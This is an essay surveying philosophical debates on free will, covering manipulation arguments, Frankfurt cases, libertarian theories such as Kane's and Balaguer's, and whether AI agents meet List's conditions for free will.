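In all four of Pereboom's cases, Plum acts on his own desires and approves of them. Nobody coerces him, and he would have acted differently if he had seen strong enough reasons to. Pereboom thinks Plum is clearly not responsible when scientists are manipulating his brain. He finds no difference between any case and the next that could make Plum responsible, so he concludes that Plum is not responsible in an ordinary determined world either. He argues that the best explanation for Plum's lack of responsibility is that factors beyond his control determine what he does in every case.

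Alfred Mele's zygote argument is meant to show, with a single case, that a determined agent cannot be free. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen thirty years later. She uses her knowledge of the laws and the complete state of the world to assemble a fertilized egg that will grow into a man, Ernie, who will decide to bring the event about. Ernie grows up healthy and thoughtful, with excellent self-control, and nobody interferes with him again. The argument is that Ernie is not free, and that a man who came from an ordinary egg in the same universe would be no freer, though Mele has not endorsed this conclusion.

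Compatibilists have two kinds of reply. A hard-line reply accepts that the cases are alike but denies that the manipulated person is unfree. Michael McKenna suggests starting with the ordinary determined Plum, whom most people would consider responsible until given a reason to doubt it, and working back to the case with the neuroscientists. If the cases really are alike, this order supports the conclusion that Plum is responsible in all of them as well as Pereboom's order supports the opposite conclusion. However, the intuition that Plum is not responsible when controlled by a radio device is much stronger than the intuition that the ordinary Plum is responsible, so McKenna's argument is less convincing than Pereboom's.

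A soft-line reply points to a relevant difference between manipulation and ordinary determinism. Demetriou (2010), in *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*, argues that Pereboom's description of the radio device is ambiguous. If the scientists produce Plum's mental states one after another, he is hardly an agent at all, and a compatibilist can agree that he isn't responsible. If they only nudge reasoning that remains his own, it no longer seems so clear that he isn't responsible.

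This reply does not help with Ernie, whom Diana leaves alone for thirty years. But his case may not show that *determinism* is the problem. Nobody chooses the constitution they start life with, whether or not their world is determined, and perhaps Ernie's story only draws attention to that luck. If so, the right conclusion would be that nobody is free in either kind of world.

These thought experiments resemble ordinary engineering. A programmer who gives a delivery robot its goals and then lets it run is in something like Diana's position, while an operator who steers a drone by radio is closer to the neuroscientists with their device. If the manipulation arguments succeed, no designed machine is free, whatever it can do, but if a hard-line reply succeeds, having a designer does not prevent a machine from being free. Engineers who train a large model usually cannot foresee its particular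 choices, as Diana could foresee Ernie's, but this seems to affect how much we can blame the engineers, not how free the model is. Adding randomness would not obviously make the machine free either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that these arguments are also a problem for compatibilists who think the world contains chance, if the chance is only noise that makes no difference to what people do.

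### Frankfurt's cases and responsiveness to reasons

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that people can be responsible even when they could not have done otherwise. In one version of his example, Black wants Jones to shoot someone and secretly has the means to control Jones's brain. He will use it only if Jones is about to decide against shooting. Jones decides to shoot for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided shooting, yet he seems as much to blame as if Black had never existed. If so, the consequence argument may prove that determined people cannot do otherwise and still leave open whether they deserve blame.

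Robert Kane and David Widerker raised a dilemma for Frankfurt's argument. Black needs a sign of what Jones will decide. If the sign is reliable because earlier events determine the decision, Frankfurt has assumed that a determined person can be responsible, which is what he set out to show. If nothing determines the decision, the sign is not completely reliable, and Jones could still have decided otherwise before Black had time to act. Frankfurt's defenders have since built more elaborate cases in which the decision is undetermined but Black rules out every alternative. Philosophers still dispute whether any of these cases works.

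John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the idea into a theory in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They imagined a learner driver whose instructor has a second set of controls. The learner turns right, and if she had tried to go anywhere else, the instructor would have made the car turn right. She guides the car, although she couldn't have made it go anywhere else. Fischer and Ravizza think this kind of guidance is enough for responsibility and is compatible with determinism.

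In their account, an agent has this control when the process that leads to the action is the agent's own and responds to reasons. The test keeps the process the same and varies the reasons. Under that process, the agent should recognize a range of reasons in an intelligible pattern, including some moral ones, and there should be at least one situation in which the agent would act on a good reason to do otherwise. Someone who steals for fun but would stop if the police were watching passes, while a compulsive thief whom no reason would stop fails. The greedy route planner responds to only a very narrow range of reasons. It responds to traffic reports, and might respond to a flood warning if its programmers had included one, but a plea to leave the road clear for an ambulance would make no difference to it.

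This test suits machines well, because an experimenter can give the same program different reasons. *Moral Agency in Silico* (Porter, 2024) applies it to language models. Porter set the models' temperature to zero, to remove chance from their answers, then gave them moral dilemmas and changed the details partway through, for instance by making one of the people involved a relative. If the models had never adjusted their decisions, that would have counted against the hypothesis that they have a compatibilist form of free will. The models did adjust their decisions, and Porter concludes that determined systems can have some degree of free will.

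The experiment shows that a deterministic system can change its decision when the facts change. It is weaker evidence that the models were responding to reasons, because a model's answer can also change with the order of the options or the wording of a question. Only a comparison between relevant and irrelevant changes would show whether the models were responding to reasons. Porter's criteria also include cognitive dissonance, which involves psychological discomfort, and a written answer about a dilemma cannot show that a model felt any.

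Daniel Dennett went further than Fischer and Ravizza in treating free will as an ordinary natural ability. In *Elbow Room* (1984) and *Freedom Evolves* (2003), he argued that the only freedom worth wanting is the ability to foresee trouble, consider options and act on the results, which animals have evolved to different degrees. He also argued that determinism does not make everything inevitable, because a creature that sees a stone coming and ducks has avoided being hit, whether or not the laws of nature determined that it would duck.

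Christopher Taylor and Dennett used chess programs to explain what "could have done otherwise" means for a determined agent. A programmer who wants to know whether a program could have castled in a game it lost learns nothing by rerunning it from exactly the same state, because it will make the same move. The programmer instead tries slightly different positions or settings. If the program castles in many of them, it could have castled, and if it never does, it probably lacks the ability. Incompatibilists can accept this as an account of competence and still say that, in the game it actually played, the program had only one move open to it.

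### List's three conditions

List builds on Dennett but requires a free agent to have alternative possibilities. Dennett cited Martin Luther, who reportedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when the Church demanded that he withdraw his criticisms. Dennett took this as a free act by a man who could not have done otherwise. List thinks Luther could have recanted, and that he refused because it would have meant abandoning his values. List also requires a free agent to be an intentional agent and to have causal control over what it does. He holds that anything meeting these three conditions has free will, whatever it is made of, though the conditions may need some fine-tuning.

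List judges whether a system meets these conditions by asking how we can best explain its behaviour. If the best explanation treats the system as an agent that chooses between options based on its beliefs and goals, that is good evidence that it is one. Similarly, physicists believe in gravity because it best explains what they observe. Dennett sometimes wrote as if being explicable in this way is all there is to being an agent, but List treats it as evidence of agency, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but is not the ability itself.

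In the first version, from December 2024, List's test was whether it is "explanatorily indispensable" to view the system as a free agent. The later version requires only good explanatory reasons for viewing it that way, a lower standard that more machines can meet.

A critic can object that language models lack intentional agency because they answer the same question differently for different users, so nothing inside them seems stable enough to be a belief. In reply, List uses an argument from Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann. Training rewards a model only for predicting text, but representing the world accurately helps it predict, so training might well produce states that work as beliefs. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found units in language models that reliably encode where places are and when events happened. This suggests that the models have at least some of the representations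 List needs, though encoding places and dates is far from having a stable set of goals.

List argues for alternative possibilities from the way people explain behaviour. A political scientist who explains a vote assumes that the voter had several parties to choose from, compared them and picked one. An engineer who asks why a self-driving car went through a junction *instead of stopping* likewise assumes that it could have stopped. In List's view, anyone who explains a system's behaviour by its beliefs and goals has already assumed that it could have acted differently. But people also ask why a heating system came on instead of staying off, and nobody infers that it had a free choice. The form of the question can't establish that a system had alternatives without some independent reason to think it is an agent.

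The committee member's raised arm illustrated the condition of causal control. The arm would still have gone up if the intention to vote yes had involved a few different neurons, so the exact state of the brain did not make the difference. A machine has this kind of control if the best explanation of its actions, at least sometimes, cites its goals and representations instead of the underlying arithmetic. A determined machine can clearly meet this condition. Determinism may even help, since a random fault between intention and action would weaken the connection between them.

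### Open at one level, fixed at another

It is hard to see how a determined machine could have alternatives. List answers that the same system can be deterministic at one level of description and indeterministic at another. The smallest example needs only two starting states:

| Exact state now | Agent-level state now | Exact next state | Agent-level next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| a<sub>1</sub> | A | b<sub>1</sub> | B |
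| a<sub>2</sub> | A | c<sub>1</sub> | C |

Suppose Ann has read a proposal, cares about the budget and has not yet decided how to vote. Many exact states of her brain fit that description. Each exact state has exactly one successor, so her brain is deterministic, but some of these states lead her to intend to vote yes and others lead her to intend to vote no. Her future is therefore open at the level where we talk about what she knows and wants, because the description at that level doesn't determine which intention she will form.

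One can object that this openness appears only because the description leaves out detail. Someone who knew that Ann was in a<sub>1</sub> would know that she was about to decide to vote yes, and could rule out C. The billiard ball's path also looked random in a coarse record, but nobody concludes that the ball has options. Ann was also never just in A, because she must always be in some exact state, and only one future follows from that state.

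List replies that beliefs, goals and choices exist only at the agent level, as do the patterns that social scientists study, so the agent-level description is more than a rough description of the brain. The only sense of "possible" that matters for an agent is therefore the one that holds the agent-level state fixed. A scientist who knew the state of every neuron in Ann's brain would still need her reasons to explain her vote. The billiard ball has no such level, because giving it goals does not make its path easier to explain. List infers that if agency is real, the possibilities that come with it are real too.

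I think the reply succeeds against the charge that the openness is mere ignorance, at least for anyone who already accepts that higher-level facts are real. It is less successful against the consequence argument. Whether Ann is in a<sub>1</sub> or a<sub>2</sub> determines how she votes, and she has no more control over which state she is in than over the distant past. Her knowledge and wishes are the same in both states, so nothing at the level of agency explains the difference. List can fairly say that she still controls her vote, because her intention, once formed, makes her arm go up or stay down. But as far as her reasons go, it is chance whether A leads to B or C. This brings List close to the luck objection to libertarianism, that an undetermined choice seems to be an accident and not something the agent controls.

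### The chess computer and the thermostat

List's test does not credit every optimizing program with free will. A chess computer considers each legal move and makes the one that scores highest on a formula its programmers gave it. We can describe it as an agent comparing options, or as a rule that assigns one next position to each position. List thinks the second description explains its play just as well without mentioning choice. As with the thermostat, viewing the computer as an agent is not clearly better, so he does not credit it with free will. He counts route planners as the same narrow kind of AI as chess computers, so the greedy van planner would presumably fail the test too.

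The chess computer is a harder case than the thermostat. There are more than 10<sup>40</sup> legal chess positions, so nobody could write out its rule as a table. To state the rule, we have to say that the computer makes the move with the highest score, which brings the goal back into the explanation. List concedes in a footnote that someone might argue this. Maier, whom List names as his closest precursor, disagrees with him about chess in *Artificial Intelligence and Free Will*. For Maier, an agent has free will if it regularly faces several options and really chooses among them. He thinks dolphins do this when they pick a route, and that our best hypothesis is that a sufficiently sophisticated AI does too. His example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself.

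Maier also considers the objection that a programmed system has no options. He accepts it for a calculator, which can only answer 8 to 4 + 4. But AlphaZero's play comes from a trained neural network, and he argues that if this still counts as programming, then whatever goes on in our own brains might too. This addresses the objection about programming, but the consequence argument never depended on whether an agent is programmed. Someone convinced by that argument will say that neither AlphaZero nor its human opponent is free.

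List's test also makes the answer depend partly on who is explaining the system. He writes that an AI system could qualify if it is so complex that non-intentional explanations are practically infeasible. If better tools later let engineers follow every step of such a system, it would be odd if it had lost its free will, since the system itself would not have changed. List can reply that the old explanation was only evidence of free will, and that the new tools showed it to be misleading. But then free will must consist in something about the system's workings, which the test doesn't specify.

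List argues that a system could have free will without being conscious, because his three conditions concern how it acts, not what it feels. Its behavior could be predictable, as his own is when he orders a soft drink in every restaurant. It could also be idle until someone prompts it, rather like a hibernating animal. And it could have free will without being morally responsible, because responsibility also requires an understanding of right and wrong.

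### Do present AI agents qualify?

List sets out criteria but does not claim that any current system meets them. Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, claims that agents combining a language model with memory, planning and the means to act do meet them. He applies the three conditions to two examples, which Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* describes. One is Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, a video game about exploring and building. Its language model proposes the next task, writes code for it, corrects the code when it fails and saves what works. The other is Spitenik, a fictional killer drone that Martela imagines with the abilities of present-day drones.

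Martela attributes free will to these agents because we have to assume they have it to understand and predict them. He calls this functional free will, as distinct from physical free will, which would require more than having the right role in explanations. List dislikes the distinction because it makes functional free will sound like a lesser kind. He thinks free will exists only at the level of agents, so there is no physical kind.

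Voyager is good evidence that a system can set itself tasks nobody specified and revise its plans when they fail. It is less clear that we need to call this free will to predict what Voyager does. Its designers gave it the overall goal of discovering as many different things as possible, and its choice of tasks follows from that goal, its inventory and its surroundings. The fictional drone adds little, since it has whatever abilities its inventor describes.

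*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by two philosophers at Sharif University of Technology, argues that List's criteria are necessary for free will but not sufficient. The philosophers think his criteria describe functional autonomy, the ability to pursue fixed goals flexibly without human intervention. They argue that strong free will also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values. They think this takes consciousness and emotions such as guilt and regret, because an agent that feels nothing cannot care about anything. They place moral responsibility at a higher level than strong free will, and all current AI systems at the level of functional autonomy.

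Critics also worry that if any sufficiently complex system counts as free, a company can avoid responsibility by saying that the system made the decision. But that would be a poor excuse even if the system were free, since an employer can be liable for what a free employee does. The danger is a reason to write careful liability laws and has no bearing on whether the system is free.

The demand that an agent be able to revise its ultimate goals is harder to answer. People sometimes give up ambitions that organized their whole lives, and List's conditions don't require a machine to be able to do that. The Sharif paper also criticizes List using Kane's stronger demand that a free agent be the ultimate source of its goals. That demand is risky to rely on, because nobody chose the temperament or upbringing that produced their first goals. It is also an open question whether revising goals requires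 feeling. A determined program could have a rule for replacing its top-level goal, and critics would then have to explain what it lacks that a person who changes careers has.

In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, Shea (2026) accepts that AI agents have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers, but argues that people have imposed those purposes from outside, whereas living things have purposes of their own. He says this remains true even when an AI system starts pursuing goals that its makers did not want. He does not think that having purposes of one's own requires biology. AI systems could develop in that direction, and he sees tiny hints of it already, but developers could also choose to keep AI systems as tools.

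The philosopher Tom Cochrane defends a similar view in *Do AI agents have minds?* (Information Age, 2026). A football player may want to run past a defender, but this makes sense only because the player wants to score, and wanting to score makes sense only as part of the game. Cochrane argues that an AI agent's sub-goals are likewise meaningless without the goals people gave it, whereas living things generate their own goals because their minds grew out of the processes that keep their bodies alive.

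Determinism makes no difference to Shea's distinction, which concerns where purposes come from. A worm would have purposes of its own even if it were deterministic, and a language model would lack them even if its output depended on quantum events. Ernie is harder to classify. He seems to have purposes of his own because he is a living man with a body to maintain, yet Diana built him to do one particular thing. Someone who thinks Ernie is unfree will say that freedom requires more than having purposes of one's own in Shea's sense, but anyone who thinks he is free may wonder why it matters so much that a machine's goals came from its designers. Shea can answer that Ernie would go on eating and avoiding danger whatever Diana wanted, while nothing matters to a chatbot in that way.

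Ruvid's *Un nuevo método permite medir el libre albedrío de la inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes ESRA, a test proposed by Paul Verschure, a psychobiologist at Miguel Hernández University in Elche. It would examine whether an AI system has the mechanisms behind six capacities, instead of whether its behaviour looks human. The capacities come in degrees, and Verschure explains them by imagining someone who finds a lost wallet while rushing to work. The finder can picture the absent owner, has needs and motives of their own, and can think of several things to do with the wallet. They can also hold back from what others would condemn, stay true to past commitments, and experience the decision as theirs. Testing for mechanisms avoids List's dependence on the explainer. But there is no agreed way to find out whether a machine experiences a decision as its own, so that part of the test is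 likely to be the most disputed.

### Caruso's scepticism

Gregg Caruso, a philosopher at Fairfield University, denies that people have free will. He discussed his book *How to Live Well Without Free Will* on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast. Introducing the episode, *Gregg Caruso on Living Well Without Free Will*, Carroll (2026) stresses that Caruso's case does not depend on determinism. Caruso calls his position hard incompatibilism. He thinks that manipulation arguments like Pereboom's show we are not free if determinism is true, and that chance events would not give us control if it is false.

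The remaining possibility is that a person might start a chain of events without any earlier event causing them to. According to *Precis of Derk Perebooms Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, Pereboom accepts that this might supply the missing control, but he thinks it conflicts with our best physical theories. He concludes that scepticism is the only position left.

Caruso rejects the kind of free will that would make people deserve blame simply for what they did, whether or not blaming them does any good. He does not deny that people make choices, or that some choices are better than others. In earlier work he compared locking up dangerous offenders to quarantining people with an infectious disease, who have done nothing to deserve it. Carroll, a compatibilist, says that he and Caruso disagree mostly about what to call things.

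Much of the disagreement between Caruso and List is like this too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* notes that many philosophers now use "compatibilism" for a claim about moral responsibility, though the word used to refer to a claim about free will. Ann, and perhaps some machine, could meet List's three conditions without deserving anything in Caruso's sense. Caruso and List still disagree about whether ordinary choice and control are enough to justify punishing people because they deserve it. Caruso's view would allow people to ground a drone that had killed the wrong person, since the purpose would be to prevent another death.

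## Arguments over whether chance gives an agent control

Caruso's claim that chance would not give people control either is much older than quantum physics. In the eighteenth century David Hume argued that we blame people for their actions because those actions come from something lasting in them, such as malice. If an action came from nothing in a person's character, he thought, it would not count against them. Anyone who accepts this and also thinks determinism rules out free will faces a dilemma. If the past fixes a choice, the choice is not up to the agent, who cannot control the past. If nothing fixes the choice, it is an accident, and accidents are not up to the agent either. Dennett notes in *Freedom Evolves* that many scientists accept both halves and conclude that we lack free will whether or not determinism is true.

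The American philosopher Dickinson S. Miller, writing as R. E. Hobart, gave the classic statement of the argument that chance does not give an agent control. In *Free Will as Involving Determination and Inconceivable Without It*, Hobart (1934) argued that any undetermined swerve in a person's choices would make them less free, though he did not claim that determinism is true and allowed that small swerves might occur. When we call someone selfish or brave, we trace what they did to the kind of person they are. An undetermined choice does not come from what the person is or cares about, so it might as well be the work of a "freakish demon" who put it into their mind. Hobart compared such a choice to a man's legs suddenly carrying him where he did not want to go.

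Hobart's demon describes a choice with no causes, but libertarians can say, as Smith pointed out against Churchland, that reasons cause a choice without guaranteeing it. In the same way, radium next to a Geiger counter causes the clicks, although on the standard reading of quantum mechanics nothing determines when each one comes. The philosopher David Wiggins made the related point that an undetermined event need not be random in the sense of being pointless.

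In *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want* (1978), Dennett used an imaginary device to show that chance need not make actions unintelligible. The device asks a person easy questions, such as whether fish swim. Once a minute, a randomizer containing radium determines whether a sign tells the person to answer with buttons or with foot pedals. Nobody can predict whether the person will next use a finger or a foot, but anyone can predict the answer. Dennett concluded that Hobart was wrong to think free will requires determinism. But the chance in this example is harmless only because it affects nothing the person cares about, and libertarians need chance to play a part in choices that matter.

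### The same choice a thousand times

Van Inwagen, who believes in free will, turned this difficulty into a thought experiment in 2000. Alice has to choose between lying and telling the truth. Nothing determines which she will do, and she tells the truth. God then returns the universe to exactly the state it was in a minute before and lets events run forward again, and he does this many times. Because the choice is undetermined, Alice tells the truth in some replays and lies in others. Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, gives figures for such a case:

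| Replays | Alice tells the truth | Alice lies | Share of lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65 | 35 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 674 | 326 | 32.6% |
| 10,000 | 6,924 | 3,076 | 30.8% |

Anyone watching would conclude that Alice has about a 30 per cent chance of lying each time, so she would be expected to tell the truth in about 700 of every 1,000 replays. Her memories, values and reasons are the same in every replay right up to the choice, so nothing about her explains why she actually told the truth instead of lying. Van Inwagen concluded that the outcome was a matter of chance, like the toss of a biased coin. In his own version, which Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* quotes, she tells the truth 493 times and lies 508 times, so the odds are nearly even.

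Buchak divides the argument into three premises: the share of lies would settle down to some definite number; if it would, then Alice's lying had a definite probability before she chose; and an act that has a definite probability beforehand is not free. Most critics deny the last premise, because they see no reason why a 70 per cent chance of telling the truth should stop Alice from telling it freely. Buchak objects to the first. Van Inwagen expected the share to settle because of the law of large numbers, which explains why the share of heads settles down over many tosses of a coin. But the law applies only to events that already have a fixed probability, and the argument was supposed to show that Alice's choice has one.

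To illustrate this, Buchak supposes that Alice lies in the first replay, tells the truth in the next 9, lies in the next 90, tells the truth in the next 900, and so on. She has then told 1 lie in 10 replays, 91 in 100, 91 in 1,000 and 9,091 in 10,000. The share of lies swings between about 9 and 91 per cent for ever. Nothing in van Inwagen's story makes such a sequence unlikely unless we assume that the choice has a probability. (The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has explored how physics might allow events that are unpredictable in this stronger way.)

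Buchak's objection defeats the argument as van Inwagen stated it, but the original worry remains. In Buchak's sequence, Alice still sometimes lies and sometimes tells the truth, and no difference in her explains why. It is hard to see why she would have more control over a choice that has no probability than over one that has a probability of 30 per cent.

### Luck

The worry does not depend on God or on replays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* states it with the example of someone who decides to steal:

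1. If the decision was undetermined, the world could have been exactly the same up to that moment and the person could have decided not to steal.
2. So nothing about the person, or about anything else before the decision, accounts for the difference between stealing and not stealing.
3. So the difference is a matter of luck.
4. If the difference is a matter of luck, the person is not responsible for the decision.

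Christopher Franklin replies to the second step. The thief wanted money, which made stealing more likely and helped to cause it. If the thief had refrained, a wish to do right would have explained that instead. So a reason explains whichever decision the thief makes. This shows that an undetermined decision can be intelligible. But the thief had both desires, each just as strong, in both cases. The wish for money explains why the thief might steal, and perhaps why stealing was more likely, but not why the thief stole rather than refrained.

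In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, Shabo compares undetermined choices with openly randomized outcomes, which nobody would call exercises of free will. He argues that libertarians cannot plausibly distinguish the two. Libertarians have looked for the difference in the agent's efforts, the moment of choosing, a special kind of causation, and the stage of thinking at which chance operates.

### Kane's self-forming actions

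Robert Kane defends a libertarian theory of free will that relies only on ordinary physical causes. In *Libertarianism*, Kane (2009) holds that free agents must be the ultimate originators of at least some of their own purposes. He allows some free choices to be determined. Luther could have been free in refusing to recant, even if his character left him unable to do otherwise, provided that his earlier undetermined choices had helped form that character. Kane calls these earlier choices self-forming actions.

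Self-forming actions happen when people are in conflict with themselves. In Kane's best-known example, a businesswoman is on her way to an important meeting when she sees an assault in an alley. She thinks she ought to stop and help but also wants to get to the meeting. She tries to resist the temptation to go on, and Kane supposes that the strength of her effort is indeterminate, much as a particle in quantum mechanics may lack an exact position and momentum. Whether she succeeds is therefore undetermined.

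Kane answers the luck objection with the example of a man who tries to break a glass tabletop by hitting it. Even if it is undetermined whether the glass will break, the man is responsible if it does, because he has succeeded in what he was trying to do. This accounts for the businesswoman's responsibility if she stops to help, but not if she goes on to her meeting. So Kane later proposed that she is trying to do both things at once. Whichever she chooses, she succeeds at something she was trying to do, for her own reasons and without anyone forcing her.

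Critics object that it is hardly rational to try to make two choices that obviously exclude each other. A more serious objection is that the man with the tabletop is responsible because he *freely* tried to break it. If a surgeon had caused his effort by stimulating his brain, he would not be. So the businesswoman's efforts can make her choice free only if they are already free, and Kane has to explain what makes them so. He answers that her earlier free choices influenced them, but the same problem arises for her earliest free choices, which came before she had shaped her character at all.

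Alfred Mele suggests that these earliest choices need very little freedom. Suppose a small boy decides not to snatch his sister's toy, although there was some chance that he would take it. He seems to deserve some credit. Responsibility could then build up over a lifetime, as people influence the odds of their own later choices. This makes the problem smaller, since less depends on the first choices, but it does not explain how even slight responsibility arises from a difference due to luck.

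The doubled effort also gives the businesswoman less control than it seems to. Suppose a gambler bets on red and on black at the same time. If red comes up, she has won by doing something she meant to do, but she did not control which colour came up. Likewise, the businesswoman may be responsible for helping, since she was trying to help, without having controlled whether she helped or hurried on.

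A different criticism, made in *Self-Forming Actions, Snap Decisions, and Indeterminism*, is that if Kane's theory of the brain is right, many snap decisions are also undetermined and meet his conditions for self-forming actions. People would then be shaping their characters largely without noticing, which is not what Kane meant by originating one's own purposes. In a doctoral thesis, Fiorello (2025) tries to weaken the luck objection by combining Kane's idea with the view that a person's identity has the form of a narrative. Such a narrative would have to do more than make sense of a choice afterwards, because the businesswoman could tell a coherent story about herself whichever option she had chosen.

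### Balaguer's torn decisions

Mark Balaguer thinks libertarians don't need to appeal to doubled efforts. In *Libertarianism*, Balaguer (2023) focuses on what he calls torn decisions, in which people have reasons for several options, feel torn about which is best, and choose without settling the question. In his example, Ralph is torn between chocolate pie and apple pie and orders chocolate. Torn decisions can also be important, as when someone has a good job offer in a city they dislike and has to reply by a deadline.

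The decision is undetermined in Balaguer's sense if each pie has about an even chance at the moment of choice and nothing outside Ralph's conscious reasons and thoughts significantly influences which he picks. It may still be determined that he will choose at that moment and that he will pick one of these two pies. An unconscious preference that shifted the odds to 80 to 20 would make the choice less than fully free.

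Balaguer argues that if Ralph's decision is undetermined in this way, he controls it. Ralph did it, since it was a conscious and intentional choice that flowed from his reasons, and nothing *made* him do it, since nothing else settled the matter. Balaguer believes that decisions are brain events and accepts that quantum events may settle which pie Ralph orders, but he says that these quantum events are parts of the decision itself. If they had come before it, something other than the choice would have decided the outcome. On this account, chance only ensures that no outside influence destroys Ralph's control, and does not create that control.

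Balaguer also replies to the rollback argument. If God replayed the scene 100 times, Ralph would order chocolate about 50 times and apple about 50 times, as we should expect if he is torn and making the choice himself.

Pereboom objects that although Ralph's reasons may have caused him to order a pie, nothing caused him to order chocolate *rather than* apple, so he did not control which one he ordered. Balaguer replies that there may be more than one kind of control. Ralph may lack the kind that requires him to cause the difference, but he has another kind that is still worth wanting.

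Both features Balaguer relies on are missing where chance comes in. A determined Ralph would also have chosen consciously, intentionally and for reasons. Indeterminism leaves open only whether he picks chocolate or apple, and his reasons were evenly balanced between them. It is true that nothing made him choose as he did, but nothing makes a radium atom decay at a particular moment either. Balaguer can answer that the atom does not choose, but then the conscious choosing makes the event Ralph's own, and the open future only rules out rival causes.

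### Agents as causes

Other libertarians agree with Pereboom that Ralph must cause the difference, and they say that he does. They hold that people, as well as events, can be causes. When Ralph chooses freely, he himself causes the choice, which is not the same as his desires or brain events causing it. Nothing causes Ralph to do so, because he is a person, and only events can be effects. Thomas Reid held this view in the eighteenth century, and Roderick Chisholm and Timothy O'Connor have defended it more recently.

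The theory needs an account of how reasons matter, because if only the agent causes a free decision, it is unclear how the agent's desires can explain it. Randolph Clarke answers that the agent and the agent's reasons both cause the decision. Suppose Leo is deciding whether to lie. His reasons for lying and his reasons for telling the truth each have some chance of causing the corresponding decision, so both decisions are open to him. But he will make either decision only if he also causes it himself.

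Hobart objected to theories of this type with a story about a German pastor who showed his villagers a locomotive and explained how all its parts worked. They nodded, then asked whether there wasn't a horse inside. Hobart thought that a self behind a person's desires, making the decisions, was like that horse. Either this self's preferences determine its choice or nothing does, so placing the decision inside a further self leaves the same dilemma.

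Van Inwagen meant the rollback argument to apply here too. Alice causes her decision in every replay, but nothing explains why she causes a decision to tell the truth in this one. A defender can answer that explanation has to stop somewhere and properly stops with Alice, since controlling something just is causing it. Asking for a further fact that fixes which way she decides is asking for determinism. This answer is consistent, but it is convincing only if we already understand what it means for a person to cause something when that causing does not consist of events.

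Buchak's point about probabilities may help the theory of agent causation, since its defenders could say that choices caused by agents have no probabilities beforehand. That would also answer Pereboom's objection that it would be a strange coincidence if all free agents' choices matched the odds set by physics. For example, if physics gives a 30 per cent chance to the brain movement involved in Alice's lying, then Alice, choosing freely, would have to lie in about 30 per cent of replays. But if free choices have no odds, defenders must explain how particles in people's brains can be exempt from probabilities that hold for particles elsewhere.

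### Chance first, then choice

All these theories put chance at the moment of choice, where it reduces control the most. In two-stage models, chance comes earlier. It helps produce the options or considerations, and a process that may be fully determined then selects among them. Many writers trace the idea to the American philosopher William James. In a lecture published in 1884, he asked his audience to imagine two universes that were alike except that he walked home along Divinity Avenue in one and Oxford Street in the other. He challenged determinists to tell, by looking at the two universes, which one was impossible. On his website The Information Philosopher, Bob Doyle interprets James as separating chance, which supplies the alternatives, from the choice that follows.

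In 1978 Dennett developed the idea that chance could affect which considerations occur to a person before a decision. He thought it would be "insane" to want chance to intervene after the person has weighed everything and seen what is best. But people usually make important decisions under time pressure, and nobody can think of every relevant point. In his example, Jones has to choose between jobs at the University of Chicago and Swarthmore College. She thinks of considerations A to F and accepts Swarthmore because of them. Later she thinks of consideration G and realizes that it would have made her choose Chicago. Whether G would occur to her in time may have been undetermined. If God replayed her week, she would choose Chicago in the replays where she thought of G in time and Swarthmore in the others, and she would have a good reason each time.

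Jones therefore differs from the thief, whose reasons were the same whichever way he decided. Dennett thought the model had other advantages. Moral education can make some considerations more likely to occur to people without dictating what they will do. People also decide when to stop deliberating, knowing they could go on, which is part of why they feel responsible. Finally, the model makes a person look more like the author of a decision. Dennett compared doing long division with finding a proof in geometry. Someone can take credit for both, but finding a proof takes invention, which he thought was intelligent selection from candidates that arise partly at random.

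In Mele's version, it is undetermined which of a person's beliefs come to mind while they deliberate. This applies only to beliefs whose coming to mind they would not control even if determinism were true, so they lose little or no control over the decision. Mele thinks they also gain what he calls ultimate control. They have it if, at every time before the decision, nothing entirely outside them was enough to make the decision happen.

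A problem remains for any incompatibilist who adopts such a model. It is not up to Jones whether G occurs to her. It is also not up to her that she will choose Swarthmore if G does not occur, because the process is determined at that stage. By a rule much like van Inwagen's Beta, it follows that her choice of Swarthmore is not up to her. Defenders can reject the rule, but many arguments for incompatibilism rely on something like it, so defenders who reject it may lose their reason for wanting chance. Laura Ekstrom, who once held a similar theory about how people form their preferences, has since criticized it and now places chance in the choice itself.

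The model has no such problem for a compatibilist, because Jones's luck is of a familiar kind. If a friend happened to forget to mention G over lunch, nobody would say that Jones did not choose her own job.

### A staged model for machines

In *A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities*, Sanchis (2018) thinks the main weakness of two-stage models is that they are easy to program. A chess program generates possible moves and then picks the best one, so under these models it would have free will. Sanchis proposes the stricter condition that an agent has free will if, after making a predictable choice, it can immediately make another choice at random.

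Sanchis gives the example of an agent that has to travel up to ten kilometres. Its rule is to take the car if it is raining, cycle if the sky is grey and walk if the weather is fine. On a fine day, the agent walks if a switch stays off. The switch may go on for reasons partly or wholly unknown to the agent, such as a change of mood, and the agent then chooses at random between taking the car, cycling, walking and staying where it is. Sanchis says that the predictable part of this process keeps the agent from behaving erratically, and that without the random part it would be like a program for booking flights.

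The model does separate the agent from a chess program, but it does so by introducing chance after the reasoning is over, the one place Dennett thought nobody could want it. If the draw treats the four options equally, then on a fine day with the switch on, the agent has a three in four chance of not doing what it judged best, and a one in four chance of not making the journey at all. By Hobart's standard, the switch plays the same role as the demon. Sanchis argues that a person who works in this way may feel that they have free will because they seem to be the source of the change. But changing one's mind for a reason, which his switch does not require, could equally produce that feeling.

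### Would pseudo-random numbers do?

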